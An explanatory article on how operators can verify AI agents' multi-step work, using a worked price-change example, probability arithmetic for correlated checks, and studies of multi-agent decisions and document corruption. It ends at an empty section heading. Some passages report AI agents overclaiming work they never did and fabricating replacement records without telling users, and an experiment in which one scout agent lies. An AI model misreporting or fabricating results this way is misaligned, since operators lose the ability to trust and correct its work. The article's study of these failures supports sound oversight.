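# How to verify AI agents' work across tools, files and dependencies

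## Delegated work, coordination failures and kinds of check

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, with little or no human input between them, using ordinary programs such as file editors, databases, web browsers and email services. It can carry out a whole office or software task from one written request. Anthropic's guide to one of its 2026 models, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, tells users to expect unattended runs that last for hours. The operator, the person or organisation that hands over the task and answers for the result, usually sees little of the work while it happens. The run ends with a message that the job is complete, but the files and records the agent changed and the emails it sent may be wrong.

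Verification needs to find errors in steps that were too hard for the model. It also needs to find errors that can occur when the model does every step competently but the parts do not fit together.

### How an agent works through a task

The software developer Simon Willison uses "agent" for a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a text called the prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, for example to list the files in a folder or change a line in a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes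 hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

The model makes a plan, looks things up, makes changes, reads the results and adjusts. Some tool calls only read information, while others produce artefacts, such as an edited file, a new database record or a message in somebody's inbox. These artefacts are normally what the operator wanted, and the final message only describes them.

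The trace, sometimes called a transcript or trajectory, is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and tool results. It is long and has gaps. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning appears as a short summary beside an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decode. The model can't hold an unlimited trace either, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and the agent works from that version afterward.

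A handoff is any point where one step, tool or agent uses what another has produced. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, to mean passing control of a conversation from one agent to a specialist agent. The wider meaning is more useful for verification because a long task has many handoffs even when there is only one agent, such as when the agent saves a list of customers and reads it back two hours later.

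### An invented example: one price in five places

Suppose a firm is raising the price of its monthly subscription from £20 to £24 on 1 March, and it asks an agent to update the price in the five places where it appears.

| Place | What the agent must change | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Database table | The plan's price and start date | What new customers pay at checkout |
| Billing configuration file | The amount to charge and the date from which to charge it | What existing customers pay each month |
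| Web page | The advertised price and date | What visitors expect to pay |
| Customer notice | The price and date in an email to all subscribers | What subscribers expect to pay |
| Finance spreadsheet | The price and start month in the revenue forecast | The firm's budget |

Each of these edits is easy, but every additional one is another chance for a mistake, so the whole job is less likely to be right than any one edit in it. For example, if four places have the date 1 March and the billing file has 1 February, the billing program will charge every existing customer the new price a month before the date in the notice. It will run without an error message, and someone who opened only the billing file would see nothing odd, because the file is valid and the amount in it is right.

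### Ability failures and coordination failures

An ability failure is an error in a step that the model cannot do correctly even with everything it needs. If the spreadsheet also called for a forecast of how many subscribers will cancel, and the model got the statistics wrong despite having all the data, that would be an ability failure. A coordination failure is an error in how parts fit together when the model can do each part correctly in isolation. The wrong date in the billing file is an example, assuming the model can type a date.

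That assumption suggests a rough test, which is to give the model the failed step again, alone, with all the relevant facts in view. If it now gets the step right, the original error probably lay in coordination. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) applies a more careful version of this idea to groups of language models that need information from one another. It automates one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition software sends all the requests for information, and in another it answers them all. Any remaining failures must come from the part that the models control.

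*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston that covers firms, markets and computer systems, defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. Five unrelated edits to five documents would therefore need no coordination. The five price edits need it because they share one price and one date, and because customers will act on some of them while the billing program acts on another. Malone and Crowston also remark that good coordination is nearly invisible and that people notice it most when it is missing, as when a hotel has no room for a guest who thought there was a reservation.

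Ability failures and coordination failures can overlap. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that have to work together, traces their breakdowns to "coordination capability gaps", which makes keeping track of a partner's work one more ability that a model may have or lack. That is reasonable, and better models may well close some of the gaps. The distinction is still useful for choosing checks. Inspecting each place by itself can expose an ability failure, but finding a coordination failure requires comparing the places with each other or comparing all of them with the same request.

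### The forms that coordination failures take

Stale information is the simplest case. An agent reads a start date of 1 March at nine o'clock, a manager changes it to 1 April at ten, and at eleven the agent writes 1 March into the billing file. Agents can also lose information during long tasks, when the conversation is condensed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that summaries written by the operator's own software can drop constraints, decisions and exact details. For example, an agent might retain "raise the price to £24" and lose "but leave annual subscribers alone until they renew".

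Mismatched assumptions arise at handoffs. The database table might hold prices in pounds and the billing file in pence, so copying the number 24 unchanged would set the subscription at 24p instead of £24. One system may start the new day at midnight in London and another at midnight in New York. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, lists conflicting assumptions and failure to pass on the full context among the problems between agents. *CooperBench* separates a further case, in which the information was available but the agent failed to integrate it. An operator who finds the right date in a message between two agents therefore still doesn't know whether the receiving agent used it.

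An agent may also do four of the five edits and stop. Recent models still do this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the November 2026 model sometimes ends its turn partway through a long task by listing what remains, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. A list of what remains alerts the operator, but if the agent forgets a web page and never mentions it, the operator gets no warning.

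Duplicated actions often happen because the agent can't tell whether its first attempt worked. If an email service takes too long to respond, for example, the agent may send a notice again, and every subscriber may receive it twice. The harm depends on the action. Setting a £20 price to £24 twice still gives £24, but adding £4 twice gives £28.

Conflicting edits need at least two parties, one of which can be a person. For example, an employee adds a spring offer to the web page while the agent is working on a copy it opened earlier. When the agent saves its copy, the price is right but the offer is gone. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same problem among agents working in parallel, where two agents may edit the same file or make incompatible changes, each unaware of the other.

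The remaining form is a final report that does not match reality. It deserves separate treatment because many operators will read the report first, and some will check nothing else.

### Why "finished" is a claim to check

The model generates the message that ends the loop the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the loop Bolin describes compares that message with the files. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

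An agent's report can be wrong in two ways, which need different remedies. One is that the report may not match the agent's own trace. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that reports work the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the delivered work. *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* (Neely, 2026) relays a more serious finding from OpenAI's audits, in which models fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

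An agent's report can also agree with the trace when the trace itself is misleading. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, describes a feature on his website that notified search engines of changed pages and displayed how many it had submitted. The number counted attempts, and the receiving service was rejecting every one. An agent that passed on that number in good faith would have reported its tool results accurately but wrongly implied that the submissions had succeeded.

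For long runs, Anthropic's documentation recommends instructing the agent to audit each claim against a tool result before reporting progress. This is sensible and addresses departures from the trace, but it doesn't help with Leth's problem. If the email service returns "accepted" and then fails to deliver, the agent has a tool result to support its claim even though subscribers received no notice. The report is still useful to an operator as a list of statements that someone can test.

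### Four kinds of check

An end-state check examines the artefacts and systems as they stand when the work is finished. It is built from postconditions, which are statements that must be true after a step, such as "the billing file and the notice contain the same start date". Anthropic's guide to evaluations cites WebArena, a set of browser tasks whose checks can confirm that an order exists in the shop's own records, since a confirmation page alone would prove little. An end-state check misses anything its author did not think to look for, and it does not show how the state came about. An agent could leave the right price in all five places and also copy the customer list to an outside service, and a check of the prices would still pass.

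Reading the trace shows what the agent did and in what order, including actions that leave no mark on the final state. A reader would find the second email there, or see that the agent never opened the file. The trace cannot show what the tools failed to return, or changes that other people made afterwards. Reading it is also slow. Anthropic advises against grading agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated.

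In output review, a person or a second model reads and judges the artefacts. It suits qualities that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the customer notice is clear. In one exacting example from Anthropic's documentation, a second model opens every web page that a draft cites, searches for the quoted words and judges whether they support the claim. Reviewers cannot see beyond the material and criteria they have. Someone with only the notice to read cannot know the date in the billing file, and a model told only to check that the output is good will, as Anthropic puts it, "rubber-stamp" it. Two checkers may also have a shared blind spot, an error that both miss for the same reason. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a model rereading its own code is a weak check for this reason, and that looking at the work in another form, by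 running the code or viewing the screen it produces, is a stronger one.

A machine-checked proof is a proof written so that a small trusted program can confirm every step. Authors commonly write such proofs in Lean, which *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes as a programming language in which a computer checks each step. A proof can cover every possible input, which no finite set of tests on a large system can do. One could in principle prove that the billing program never charges a customer more than the amount in its configuration file, for any customer on any date. The proof would cover only that formal statement, so it would not show whether the firm chose that amount or whether the email gave the same date.

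Any of the four kinds of check can be advisory or can block the work until it passes. Meiklejohn regards blocking checks as the strongest arrangement. When an action can't be undone, like sending the customer notice, the timing of a check matters as much as its kind.

### What was asked, and whether it was right

All four kinds of check compare the work with some statement of what it should be, and that statement can itself be wrong. For example, the firm's finance director might have meant £24 before tax, while the request gave only "£24". The agent then puts £24, tax included, in all five places. The prices match, the trace shows no errors and a reviewer finds the notice clear, but the firm earns less than it intended on every subscription sold at that price. The request might also have omitted a sixth place where the price appears, such as an app store listing.

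Requests also leave gaps. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* observes that the model fills each gap with its best guess of what its user wants, and that more work brings more gaps. The company's guide to evaluations points out that two engineers can read the same specification differently. It also describes a case where the written standard was at fault. An earlier Claude model, asked to book a flight in a test, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result.

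Checking that the work matches the request is therefore separate from checking that the request was right. Tests, traces, reviewers and proofs can provide much of the evidence for the first, but the second requires someone to go back to the finance director and ask about the tax.

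## Theory: how errors combine and what a check can tell

An operator who knows roughly how often an agent gets a single edit right can estimate how often it will get a whole job right, and how much a passed check should raise confidence in the result. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding whether errors are independent is hard. Errors are independent if one error makes another neither more nor less likely. An operator who assumes independence will tend to somewhat underestimate how often long jobs succeed, and may greatly overestimate how reliable repeated checks are.

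### How errors add up across steps and pairs

If a job needs n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. If each of five price edits has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.99^5, or about 95%. With a hundred such edits, the chance is about 37%.

The five places must also be consistent with each other. Each of k places pairs with k − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or ten for five places. If each pair is consistent 98% of the time, all ten are consistent 0.98^10, or 82%, of the time, and the whole price change is right about 78% of the time (0.95 × 0.82). Most of the failures come from inconsistent pairs, which alone would spoil about 18 jobs in 100, compared with about 5 for the edits alone. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of places.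 Ten places have 45 pairs, and the chance that everything is right falls to 36%, although the ten edits alone would all be right 90% of the time.

Counting ten separate chances of a mismatch overstates the risk for a fact as simple as a start date. If the database agrees with the billing file, and the billing file agrees with the notice, the database must agree with the notice. Four matches therefore settle all ten pairs, and the estimate for the whole job rises to about 88%. Other pairings do need separate agreement. For example, the web page and the notice must describe the same group of customers, and the database and the billing file must use compatible units. This is a good reason to keep one reference record of the price, the date and the customers affected, so that the operator can compare each of the five places with the record instead of with every other place.

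*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold even when errors aren't independent. A chain of steps can't be more reliable than its weakest step, and its chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' chances of failure. If the five edits and ten pairings are treated as fifteen steps, the whole price change must be right between 75% and 98% of the time. The 78% estimate, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range. Errors with a common cause cluster in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no error. For example, an agent might misread the date once and copy it into all five places.

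The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected, so an agent that rereads and corrects its files can do better than p^n. Its assumption that p is the same in short and long jobs is harder to defend.

### Ord's half-life model and its critics

METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often AI agents completed the same tasks. Agents failed more often on tasks that took people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task (a constant hazard rate). The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete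 a quarter of two-hour tasks.

This is the continuous form of p^n, the curve produced by a long chain of equal subtasks when failing any one of them fails the whole task. If T is the half-life, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). High reliability therefore requires very short tasks. The longest task that the agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

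Ord presented the half-life model as suggestive and noted that it was fitted to one set of tasks. The data already fit it less well at the 80% level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that models' 80% limits are four to six times shorter than their 50% limits, whereas a constant hazard implies about three times. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to rise or fall, and found that it fell for every model. If the hazard does fall, agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model implies, and worse on short ones. But METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two differ by a factor of twenty on the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time. These 99% limits are the ones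 an operator would most like to know, but Ord concludes that they are "deeply uncertain".

A hazard curve can fall even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success in each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Agents survive the first hour on 60% of tasks and both hours on 45%, so 75% of the runs that survive the first hour also survive the second. The hazard seems to drop from 40% to 25%, although it is constant within every task, because most of the hard tasks failed in the first hour. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

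Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The model ran each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. A second model showed a larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the effect.

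Both models are far weaker than the best current agents, so the size of the drop may be different for those agents. The result still undermines the common shortcut of measuring p in a short trial and raising it to the power of the number of steps in a long job. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured the decline over long workflows, likewise warns that passing a test of typical length is almost no evidence of how an agent will perform twenty steps later.

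### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A firm that uses an agent to change prices every quarter needs the agent to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure this kind of reliability. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a 78% chance of success, three attempts all succeed 47% of the time, and at least one succeeds 99% of the time. The 99% is useful only if the operator can identify a successful attempt.

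A modest number of runs is enough to estimate both pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, and 20 of these contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures every group of three includes a success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones, a condition that is easy to break in practice. For example, if the first attempt at the price change has already altered the billing file, the second attempt is a different task.

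Repeated attempts at the same task usually have more similar results than they would if they were independent. In the τ-bench results for retail, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight attempts at a task would have succeeded 2% of the time. The measured figure was about 25%, because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the pattern persists. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was right in all three attempts on 31% of one group of tasks and wrong in all three on 46%, so its results varied on only 23%.

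Rerunning a job can thus expose an erratic agent. It is much less useful for catching an error the agent makes every time, because three runs that give the same wrong date will agree.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the firm has a check that accepts 95% of correct price changes and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 price changes, 780 are correct and 220 are wrong. The check accepts 741 of the correct ones and 66 of the wrong ones, which are false passes. A price change that passes therefore has a 741 in 807 chance of being correct, or about 92%, up from 78% before the check. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The check also rejects 193 price changes, 39 of which are correct, so about one rejection in five is a false alarm.

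A second check of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, accepts 704 of the remaining right jobs and about 20 of the wrong ones. This raises confidence that an accepted job is right to about 97%.

Aksu expresses the same calculation in odds. Before any check, the odds that the work is right are 780 to 220, or about 3.5 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the rate at which the check accepts correct work divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong work, here 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. This multiplier is a convenient guide to improving a check. Halving the false passes, from 30% to 15%, doubles the multiplier and raises confidence after one pass to 96%, while accepting all correct work instead of 95% barely changes the multiplier. If a check accepts right and wrong work equally often, its multiplier is one and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

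The starting odds matter as much as the check. If the agent gets a harder job right only 20% of the time, the same pass would leave the operator only 44% confident in the result. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a starker example from the search for security flaws, in which only 1% of proposed findings are real. A checker that accepts 90% of real findings and 1% of false ones would then accept more false findings than real ones.

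Operators often have an agent retry until its work passes a check. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that if each attempt starts afresh and faces the same check, the error rate among accepted results doesn't depend on how many attempts the operator allows. In the price example, the error rate stays at 8%, and the agent needs 1.24 attempts on average to pass, by a formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026). Retrying therefore yields more accepted work of the same quality. An agent that sees why it failed may do better if it repairs the fault, or worse if it repairs only what the check covers.

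### Checks that miss the same errors

Running an identical check again on the same files adds no information. The 66 wrong jobs that passed will pass again, and confidence stays at 92%. Most real pairs of checks fall between this case and full independence. Two reviewers with different habits may still miss the same error because they rely on the same summary of the request. If the summary leaves out the exemption for annual subscribers, neither will notice that the agent has ignored it.

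Even a small blind spot shared by all the checks limits how much adding more checks can help. In the last column of the table below, a tenth of all wrong price changes contain an error that no check can detect. A single check still accepts 30% of all wrong changes, including that tenth, and each check independently accepts 95% of right changes.

| Checks passed | Chance the work is right, independent checks | Same check repeated | A tenth of errors invisible to all |
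|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 91.8% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91.8% | 95.5% |

The last column starts to fall after four checks because each further check rejects another 5% of the remaining correct jobs, while all the invisible errors still pass.

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) gives a general theory of why each further check has less effect than the one before. Errors that get past one check are disproportionately the kind that similar checks miss. Depending on how the checks treat unusual but correct work, adding more can keep helping, stop helping or do harm. In one example, an operator who assumed the checks were independent would expect about six failures per million after ten checks, but the true rate was 1.8%. Han recommends changing the type of check, by using a different family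 of models, another source of evidence or a tool that tests the work directly.

Agreement between checkers can be a bad sign. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers a group of AI workers who vote on an answer. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten a shared failure makes each of them wrong 90% of the time. The majority is wrong in about 12% of all cases, but 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. If the shared failure makes each worker wrong only 80% of the time, unanimous votes are wrong slightly less often than majority votes overall. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't justify skipping a check when the operator doesn't know how severe the shared failures are.

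### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

The classic evidence on independence comes from human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a voting program takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will seldom fail on the same input, and the vote will be much more reliable than any single version. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions do fail independently. Students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on one million more. A separate, heavily tested program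 supplied the correct answers.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

Some of the common mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer keeps only a limited number of digits. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged.

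Knight and Leveson acknowledged the experiment's limits. It used one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They also noted that many faults in large systems occur where components connect, which their small programs could not show. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

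Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results supported both parts of that conclusion. The 48 accepted versions had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Even so, majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. A second check is therefore still useful when its errors overlap with the first's, as long as the operator doesn't multiply the error probabilities as if they were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

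### Checking at the end or at each handoff

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers where to check for errors when copying a file from one computer to another. The disk can misread the file, a program can garble it in memory, the network can lose part of it, and either computer can crash. A designer could make every stage more reliable, or could have the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole content) and compare it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This comparison catches damage from any stage. Improving individual stages doesn't remove the need for it, because even a perfect network can't protect the file from a bad disk.

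They illustrated the danger with a case at MIT, where a network checked each packet of data on every hop between gateways, the computers that link one local network to the next. Programmers therefore assumed that transmission was reliable. But one faulty gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while the data was inside it, between the checked hops. Over time this corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

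For the price change, the ends are where the firm's customers and staff see the result. An end-to-end check would generate a test invoice for an existing customer dated 15 February and another dated 15 March, load the public web page as a visitor would, and open the notice in a real inbox. Inspecting the billing file checks only an intermediate stage. Saltzer and colleagues make the same distinction about delivery receipts, where the sender usually cares whether the other machine acted on a message rather than whether the message arrived. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the argument to chains of AI agents and concludes that only the application at the end and its human owners can judge whether an answer is correct.

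Checking earlier mainly reduces repeated work. Suppose a job has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and checks are perfect. With one check at the end and a fresh start after each failure, the agent needs 2.7 complete attempts on average, or about 273 steps. With a check after every step, it repeats only the failed step and needs about 101. With four checks, one after every 25 steps, it needs about 129, so a few well-placed checks provide most of the saving. Saltzer and colleagues accepted this point for long transfers over unreliable networks. They described early checks as a way to improve performance, with the final check still needed to ensure correctness, and called their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

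Early checks also make errors easier to locate. If a test invoice shows the wrong amount, the fault could be in the request, the database, the billing file or the billing program. Checking the price when the agent copies it from the database to the billing file leaves far fewer places to look. *VReAct* (2026), a proposed design for agents with built-in checks, stresses that one unchecked intermediate result can contaminate everything after it. The receiving step also needs a way to refuse bad input. Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8* (2026) observes that ordinary distributed software has established methods for this, while research on groups of agents has barely explored it.

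Saltzer and colleagues could rely on a final check because a failed file transfer is easy to repeat. The firm can't retry the customer notice in this way, so it has to check the notice against the other four places before sending it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes this kind of deadline in its measure of coverage, the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines. The measure doesn't account for how good the checks were.

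But checks at handoffs can't replace the final check. If the agent makes the five edits in a row, there are only four handoffs but ten pairs of places to compare. The handoff checks might never compare the database with the finance spreadsheet.

### When delegation pays

Delegating a job makes financial sense when the cost of running the agent, plus the cost of checking, plus the expected cost of missed errors, is less than the cost of doing the job oneself. If the operator discards rejected work and runs the job again, the left side is:

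(cost of one run + cost of one check) ÷ share of work accepted + share of accepted work that is wrong × cost of a missed error

Dividing the average cost of a run by the share of runs accepted gives the cost per accepted run, including the failed attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says the cost must be calculated this way and must include the effort of recovery and review. For example, undoing a half-finished price change may well cost more than the run itself.

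Suppose the price change would take an employee two hours and cost £120, while an agent run costs £5 and each check costs £20. With the single check described above, each accepted result costs about £31, and 8% of accepted results are wrong. Delegating to the agent then saves money if a missed error costs less than about £1,090. Running two independent checks on every attempt raises the cost per accepted result to £62 but cuts the share that are wrong to under 3%, which raises the limit to about £2,110. The second check saves money only when a missed error costs more than about £570.

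A billing error could easily exceed these limits. If 5,000 subscribers paid the new price a month early, and each refund cost £2 to handle, the refunds would cost £10,000 to handle in total. With two checks, the expected cost of delegating would then be about £336, nearly three times the employee's £120. If the firm instead spent £40 on a single stronger check, such as a set of test invoices, that accepted only 1% of wrong work, the expected cost would fall to about £90. A fair comparison also includes the employee's mistakes, which at an error rate of 1% would raise the expected cost of doing the job by hand to £220.

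Whether delegating to an agent saves money also depends on the length of the task. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life with the cost of failed attempts. In its model, an agent's cost per successful result grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it. If the agent is ten times cheaper per hour of work, delegation stops saving money at about 3.3 half-lives. If it is a hundred times cheaper, the limit is still only about 6.6. The doubts about the half-life apply to this calculation too, and it assumes that every failure means starting again from the beginning. If an operator can check the work at handoffs and resume from the last good one, the cost grows much more slowly.

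## Experiments on agents: failures between steps, files and agents

Researchers can distinguish coordination failures from ability failures in a group of agents by giving one agent the same task and all the facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a "hidden profile" test of this kind, which psychologists have long used on human groups.

Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, in settings such as hiring or buying a property. The facts that all four agents held favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents held should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. Over 400 episodes with each model, groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Single agents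 that were given all the facts and decided alone were right almost every time.

Human groups fail in the same way, according to Anthropic. Members never mention what only they know, or they stop pressing the point once the others agree with each other. In the price change, one agent might have read the contract that exempts annual subscribers while three others have not. If it mentions the exemption once and the rest carry on, an operator who counts votes will find three or four agents agreeing on the wrong customers.

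Telling agents to trust each other more would help in the hidden profile test but do harm in another of Anthropic's experiments. There, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have caught the lies by comparing the reports, which overlapped. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An operator can avoid part of this problem by having agents pass on the contract itself, so that the receiving agent can read the clause and doesn't have to judge whether to trust the sender.

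### What repeated editing does to documents

A single model can also lose information when it works on a document in separate sessions connected only by that document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), five to ten editing tasks, and related files that none of the tasks require.

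Grading an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its reverse. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. A new session, with no memory of the original, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference in content is damage. The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the previous one's output.

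A program written for each field compares the restored document with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100%. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. General-purpose comparisons, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, matched these scores only moderately well.

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 about 72%. These three models, the best of the 19, lost an average of 25%, compared with 50% across all 19. Scores after two edits did not reliably predict scores after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48% and 64% after 20.

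The losses were mostly large and sudden. A model would get through several round trips almost perfectly, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Half of the Claude 4.6 Opus runs and 38% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs had at least one such drop. This helps an operator who compares versions after each edit, because large changes are easier to find. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which a count of ledger entries would reveal, but the best models mostly left entries in place with errors in them, so the operator has to check the content too.

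Python code was the exception. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. By this standard, 17 of the 19 models were ready for Python, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for only 11 of the 52 fields. Operators therefore have little reason to assume that an agent that handles code well will handle a ledger equally well. Splitting, merging and classifying, which involve the whole document, caused more damage than local changes to the text.

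Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code. The models lost about 6 points more on average than they did without the tools, and GPT 5.4 lost about 3 more. The tools at least doubled the amount of text that the models had to read, and the models still made most edits by writing out files instead of running code to make a precise change. Irrelevant files did more harm the longer the work went on. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, finishing at 91% with documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% with documents of 10,000 tokens.

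The tool experiment used a basic agent loop, which Laban and colleagues say was not state of the art, and the newest OpenAI model they tested dates from March 2026. Progress had been fast up to then, as GPT 4o, from 16 months earlier, kept less than 15% of the content. The 25% figure is therefore probably too high for current agents with good editing tools. The round trip is still useful because an operator can run it on the firm's own documents with any model. But a model that ignores both instructions returns a perfect document, so an operator would have to check, as Laban and colleagues did, that the model really attempted the edits.

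Office files are also hard to check because much of what matters in them is hidden. In *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, agents did best on Excel when the tasks were single operations and worst on Excel when they were full workflows. The study attributes much of the difficulty to tight dependencies between parts of a file. For example, changing one cell can affect formulas elsewhere. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in Word. A Word document is a compressed bundle of text files, and some agents unpacked it, edited one file correctly and repacked it. The software they used could rename labels that other parts of the bundle still referred to, and Word might then reject the document or silently drop the changes. Someone who read only the edited text would miss this error, but might catch it by opening the document in Word.

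### Actions that succeed but return an error

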